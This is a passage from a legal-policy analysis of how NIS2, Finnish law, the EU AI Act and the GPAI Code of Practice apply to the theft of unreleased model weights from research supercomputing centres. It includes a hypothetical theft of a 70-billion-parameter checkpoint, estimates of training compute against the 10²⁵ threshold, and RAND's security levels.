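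The centre's terms of use can lower the score further. Under the Implementing Regulation, compensation to customers counts towards a provider's financial loss. A centre that excludes its liability, as CSC largely does for LUMI, would normally pay no compensation. The theft would then cost it little more than the investigation, which weakens the financial case for protecting its users.

Ignoring harm to users altogether would be hard to reconcile with Article 21(1). An authority would have a weaker case against a centre that had considered the harm, accepted the risk and documented why. Finland's act gives centres another defence, because section 9 ties the measures to the direct effects that an organisation can reasonably foresee. If the project leader never mentioned an unreleased model, CSC could argue that it had no reason to expect a theft worth millions.

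The same section lets Traficom issue technical rules on the special features of a sector. Traficom could use this power to require computing centres to ask each project about unreleased models. The Commission's January 2026 proposal would stop member states from adding such requirements for cloud and data centre providers, so the rule would then have to come from the Commission.

### A stolen 70-billion-parameter checkpoint

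Suppose a university group has trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on a national supercomputer and has not released it. At two bytes per parameter, the weights file takes up about 140 gigabytes. An intruder steals a doctoral student's login key, logs in as the student and copies the file from project storage. A ten-gigabit link could transfer it in under two minutes. The intruder could also round the weights to four bits each before copying, which would shrink the file to 35 gigabytes and leave the model usable.

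The transfer does not slow the service. Under the Implementing Regulation, monitoring should detect unusual outbound traffic, but 140 gigabytes is a normal transfer at a centre whose users move far larger data sets. If the student's account normally sends data to one university and this transfer goes to a rented server abroad, an alarm on the destination might work better than one on the volume.

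Assume that the centre is a covered cloud provider and discovers the theft a week later. The table applies the reporting criteria.

| Criterion | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Financial loss for the centre | Probably not | The centre pays for an investigation, while the developer bears most of the harm |
| Theft of the centre's own trade secrets | No | The model belongs to the university group |
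| Death or damage to health | No | The model has no medical use |
| Malicious access that could severely disrupt operations | Probably not | One ordinary account can do little to the machine |
| Malicious breach of the confidentiality of data related to the service | Yes, on the broader reading | The intruder copied a file that the service stores for a user |

The financial criterion misses most of what is at stake. Training such a model could take around 4.4 million processor hours, worth about €9 million at an assumed price of €2 an hour. A thief gets the result without paying for it, but the centre loses nothing comparable, and the developer still has its copy and loses only exclusive control of the model.

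The trade secret criterion covers only the provider's own secrets, as the law firm A&O Shearman confirms in its summary, *EU digital providers under NIS2 get final implementing regulation on cybersecurity*. A centre that relied on ENISA's one-page graphic, *Implementing Regulation*, could get this wrong, because the graphic lists "the exfiltration of trade secrets" without specifying whose.

If the intruder had gained administrator rights, the centre would probably have to report the break-in, whatever the intruder took, because that access could severely disrupt operations.

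The remaining criterion, confidentiality, covers data "related to the provision" of the cloud service. The rules for other providers support the broader reading, which includes users' files. Article 5 uses the same phrase for domain name services but makes an exception for errors in the data of fewer than 1,000 domain names. Much of that data comes from customers, so the exception would be unnecessary if the phrase covered only the provider's own records. Article 6 uses a narrower phrase for domain registries, data related to "technical operation", which the Commission could also have used for clouds. The comparison is not conclusive, because a domain name service cannot run without its customers' records, whereas a cloud can run without any particular checkpoint.

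If the student had instead accidentally made the directory readable to everyone on the machine, and a colleague had copied the model without bad intent, the centre would have to report the breach only if it affected more than 5 per cent of the service's users in the EU. A project with 20 members at a centre with 3,000 users accounts for less than 1 per cent.

Finland's reporting duty is wider. Section 11 of the act keeps the general definition of a significant incident, which includes considerable damage to another person or organisation, and adds the Commission's criteria to it. CSC might therefore have to report the theft because of what the developer lost, even on the narrow reading of the confidentiality criterion. CSC could reply that section 5 replaces the Finnish criteria with the EU ones, which is difficult to reconcile with section 11.

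### What changes with other facts

If the group planned to release the model weights openly a month after the theft, the thief gets access a month early. On the broader reading, the centre would still have to report the theft, because the criterion on malicious breaches does not depend on harm.

An openly released model also needs protection from tampering. An intruder who alters the weights just before publication can harm everyone who downloads them, whereas theft harms mainly the developer. NIS2 covers integrity as well as confidentiality. The group can help by storing a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint elsewhere and checking the weights against it before release.

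**The host is an exempt university.** If the group had copied the checkpoint to a campus cluster outside NIS2 and the thief had taken it from there, the university would have no NIS2 duty to secure the file or report the theft. Better security for the group's other copies would not have prevented this theft. Trade secrets law could give the developer a claim against the thief, but it does not require a host to have good security. The GDPR would apply only if the stolen files contained personal data, and a model might count if someone can extract personal data from it.

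If the developer is a company, it can usually show that an unreleased model has commercial value. For the model to count as a trade secret, the company must also have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, and storing it in a directory open to every user could undermine that claim. A company that sells online access to its models may itself be a cloud provider under NIS2. If so, it would have to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that its trade secrets had been stolen, even though the thief broke into the centre's machine. It would therefore have reason to require prompt notice from the centre in its contract.

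| Situation | Must the host secure the file under NIS2? | Who must report the theft under NIS2? |
|---|---|---|
| University model, host covered as a cloud provider | Yes | The host, on the broader reading |
| University model due for open release, host covered as a cloud provider | Yes, but against a smaller risk | The host, on the broader reading |
| Host is a university outside NIS2 | No | Nobody, unless the developer is covered |
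| Host covered only as a research organisation | Yes | The host, if the damage to the developer is considerable |
| Developer is a covered cloud company | Yes, if the host is covered | The developer, and also a host that is a cloud provider, on the broader reading |
| The host developed the model itself and is a covered cloud provider | Yes | The host, if the weights are its trade secret or on the broader reading |

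The research organisation's duty to report this theft is clearer than the cloud provider's, because damage to others counts under the directive's general definition.

### The AI Act's duty on model providers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, addresses the security of model weights more specifically than NIS2 does. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 115, reproduced by Springlex (2024), mentions model theft and suggests "securing model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets".

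A model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities". Article 51 presumes this if training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, but may still argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, and it can change the threshold.

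The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a provider of a model as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A supercomputing centre therefore does not become a provider by running the machine. A developer of a model with systemic risk would have to secure the physical infrastructure, which belongs to the centre or to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. To do this, the developer would need contractual commitments from the centre, and standard terms under which people use the service at their own risk are a poor basis for them.

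Sometimes the centre and the provider are the same organisation. The Barcelona centre has its own language models, and ETH Zurich, which includes the Swiss supercomputing centre, helped to develop Apertus. The AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, including providers in Switzerland.

#### Unreleased and research models

The AI Act does not apply to models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) also excludes research and development on a model before its release. The Act therefore does not cover a university if only its own researchers use its model, and a group that plans to publish its model could argue that the Act does not yet protect the stored checkpoint.

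Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that models they never release may still fall under the AI Act. Recital 97 supports this for models with systemic risk, which it says should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models also count a model's life from the start of its main training run. A checkpoint may be most worth stealing halfway through training, but it is unsettled whether Article 55 covers it at that stage, because neither a recital nor guidelines can override Article 2(8).

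A university that releases weights free of charge could also argue that it is not "making the model available" under the Act, which defines this as supplying the model "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the supply is free. A purely academic release might fall outside that definition, but one that a university promotes to companies looks more like a commercial activity.

### How close national models come to the threshold

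Researchers commonly estimate training computation by multiplying a model's parameters by its training tokens, the word fragments it learns from, and then by six. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training program corrects it. Apertus, the Swiss model, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens:

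6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is 63 per cent of the threshold. The table shows the same calculation for models trained on other public machines, including ALIA (the Barcelona centre's largest Spanish model) and Minerva (an Italian model).

| Model | Machine | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Alps | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% |
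| ALIA | MareNostrum 5 | 40 billion | 9.4 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 23% |
| BLOOM | Jean Zay | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 4% |
| Poro | LUMI | 34 billion | 1 trillion | 2.0 × 10²³ | 2% |
| Minerva | Leonardo | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1% |

These estimates leave out some of the computation. BLOOM has far more parameters than Apertus, but its training took about a sixteenth as much computation because it used much less text.

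None of the five models meets the presumption, so their developers have no security duty under Article 55 unless the Commission designates the model. The lighter duties in Article 53, which apply to all general-purpose models, cover documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data, but not security. The Act exempts developers who publish their weights under a free licence from some of the documentation duties.

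The margin is smaller than it appears in the table. A model the size of Apertus would reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations if trained on about 24 trillion tokens. JUPITER, at Jülich, has roughly 24,000 graphics processors. If each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum, the whole machine would reach the threshold in twelve days. No ordinary project gets the whole machine for that long, but a project with a quarter of it could reach the threshold in seven weeks.

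### What the Code of Practice requires for weights

Article 55 does not define "adequate" security. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025. Providers can sign the Code and use it to demonstrate compliance, or do so in another way.

Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to withstand. These must include outside attackers who do not work for a state, and insiders. For unreleased weights, the Code lists measures that a signatory must either adopt or replace with something that achieves the same aim:

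- a register of every device and location that holds a copy
- access controls that stop people from copying the weights to unmanaged devices, with an alarm if someone does
- strong encryption in storage and in transit
- decryption only into temporary memory, for legitimate use
- a short list of people and programs with access, which the provider reviews at least every six months
- restricted physical access to the data centre.

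A typical research supercomputing centre would have difficulty meeting most of this list. Training programs write dozens of checkpoints to a shared file system, and project members copy them to their universities and log in from unmanaged laptops. NIS2 would allow a centre to accept the risk from these practices as proportionate, whereas under the Code the provider should know where every copy is.

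The Code also fills a gap in the Act's incident reporting. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers deaths, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment. Theft of weights does not clearly fit this definition. Under the Code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. NIS2 sets a much shorter deadline of 24 hours, but a report under the Code would go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

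The security commitment ends once the provider publishes the weights. It does not apply to a model that is less capable than a model anyone can already download. A national model could therefore be exempt under the Code even if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

### Changes to the AI Act in 2026

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. The official text on EUR-Lex goes directly from an amendment to Article 50 to one to Article 56, on codes of practice.

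That amendment removed the Commission's power to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, so the Commission cannot use that procedure to turn the Code's measures for weights into general rules. Article 55 still refers to an "approved code of practice", apparently left over from the earlier wording.

The larger change came on 2 August, when the Commission's enforcement powers over model providers took effect. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Act as a whole is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

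The Commission has started with the largest companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A university consortium whose model is well below the threshold is unlikely to be a priority.

### RAND's security levels

Neither NIS2 nor the AI Act specifies which attackers a computing centre should be able to keep out. Nevo and colleagues proposed a scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting an unknown software flaw, and set out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should probably stop.

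| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

A centre that implements NIS2 well, with multi-factor login, prompt patching and trained staff, would meet much of SL2. This is an inference, because RAND wrote the levels for AI companies and nobody appears to have published a rating of a research supercomputer. In May 2020, intruders got into several centres with stolen credentials, which suggests those centres were at or below SL2.

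SL3 corresponds roughly to the Code's minimum goal, since both include insiders, but it is hard to reconcile with how research computing works. RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access and limiting how data can leave. With an outbound limit of one gigabyte an hour, stealing a 140-gigabyte checkpoint would take almost six days, giving staff time to notice. The same limit on the whole machine would stop climate scientists from collecting their results, so a centre could impose it only on a separate storage area.

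An open research machine is unlikely to reach SL4 or SL5. RAND concluded that even the leading AI companies would need help from national security agencies to withstand the most capable states. To protect a model that a foreign state badly wanted, a public centre would probably need separate machines, like those France's CEA uses for weapons simulations.

### Do weights need a rule of their own?

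A general law has advantages for a research centre. The same measures protect everything on its disks, including genomes, engine designs and unpublished drug research, which may be just as valuable as a language model. A separate rule for weights would go out of date as techniques change. It would also do little for most national models, because their developers publish them. A thief can usually download a stronger model for free, and the Code's exemption for less capable models reflects this.

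Strict secrecy would also hinder research. Many of these models exist so that outsiders can study how developers built them, and some teams publish intermediate checkpoints for that purpose. Controls designed for a commercial laboratory would slow this research to protect files that will soon be public.

Those arguments are weaker for models that companies bring to public machines. A start-up at one of the EU's AI Factories may owe almost all its value to one unreleased model. A general law could protect such a model if the centre knew about it and counted the customer's loss as a serious impact, but NIS2 guarantees neither. The centre can restore most damaged systems from a backup, but it cannot undo the theft of a model.

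The AI Act's threshold is a poor substitute because it measures the computation used in training. Training methods keep improving, so a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations may be able to do things that once required far more. A small protein-design model could also be more dangerous if misused than a much larger Finnish language model. But the protein model may not count as a general-purpose model, and then Article 55 would not apply however much computation it used.

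A full set of special rules seems excessive for machines whose best-known models are public. A narrower duty would address most of the problem. The centre would ask each project whether it will store unreleased weights and how much harm their theft would cause, then offer separate storage to those that need it. In Finland, an authority could require this under existing powers, and the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking could write it into its hosting agreements. The duty has to be limited to unreleased models, because a duty covering all weights would also apply to the public models that students download each day, and staff would spend much of their time guarding files that anyone can get elsewhere.
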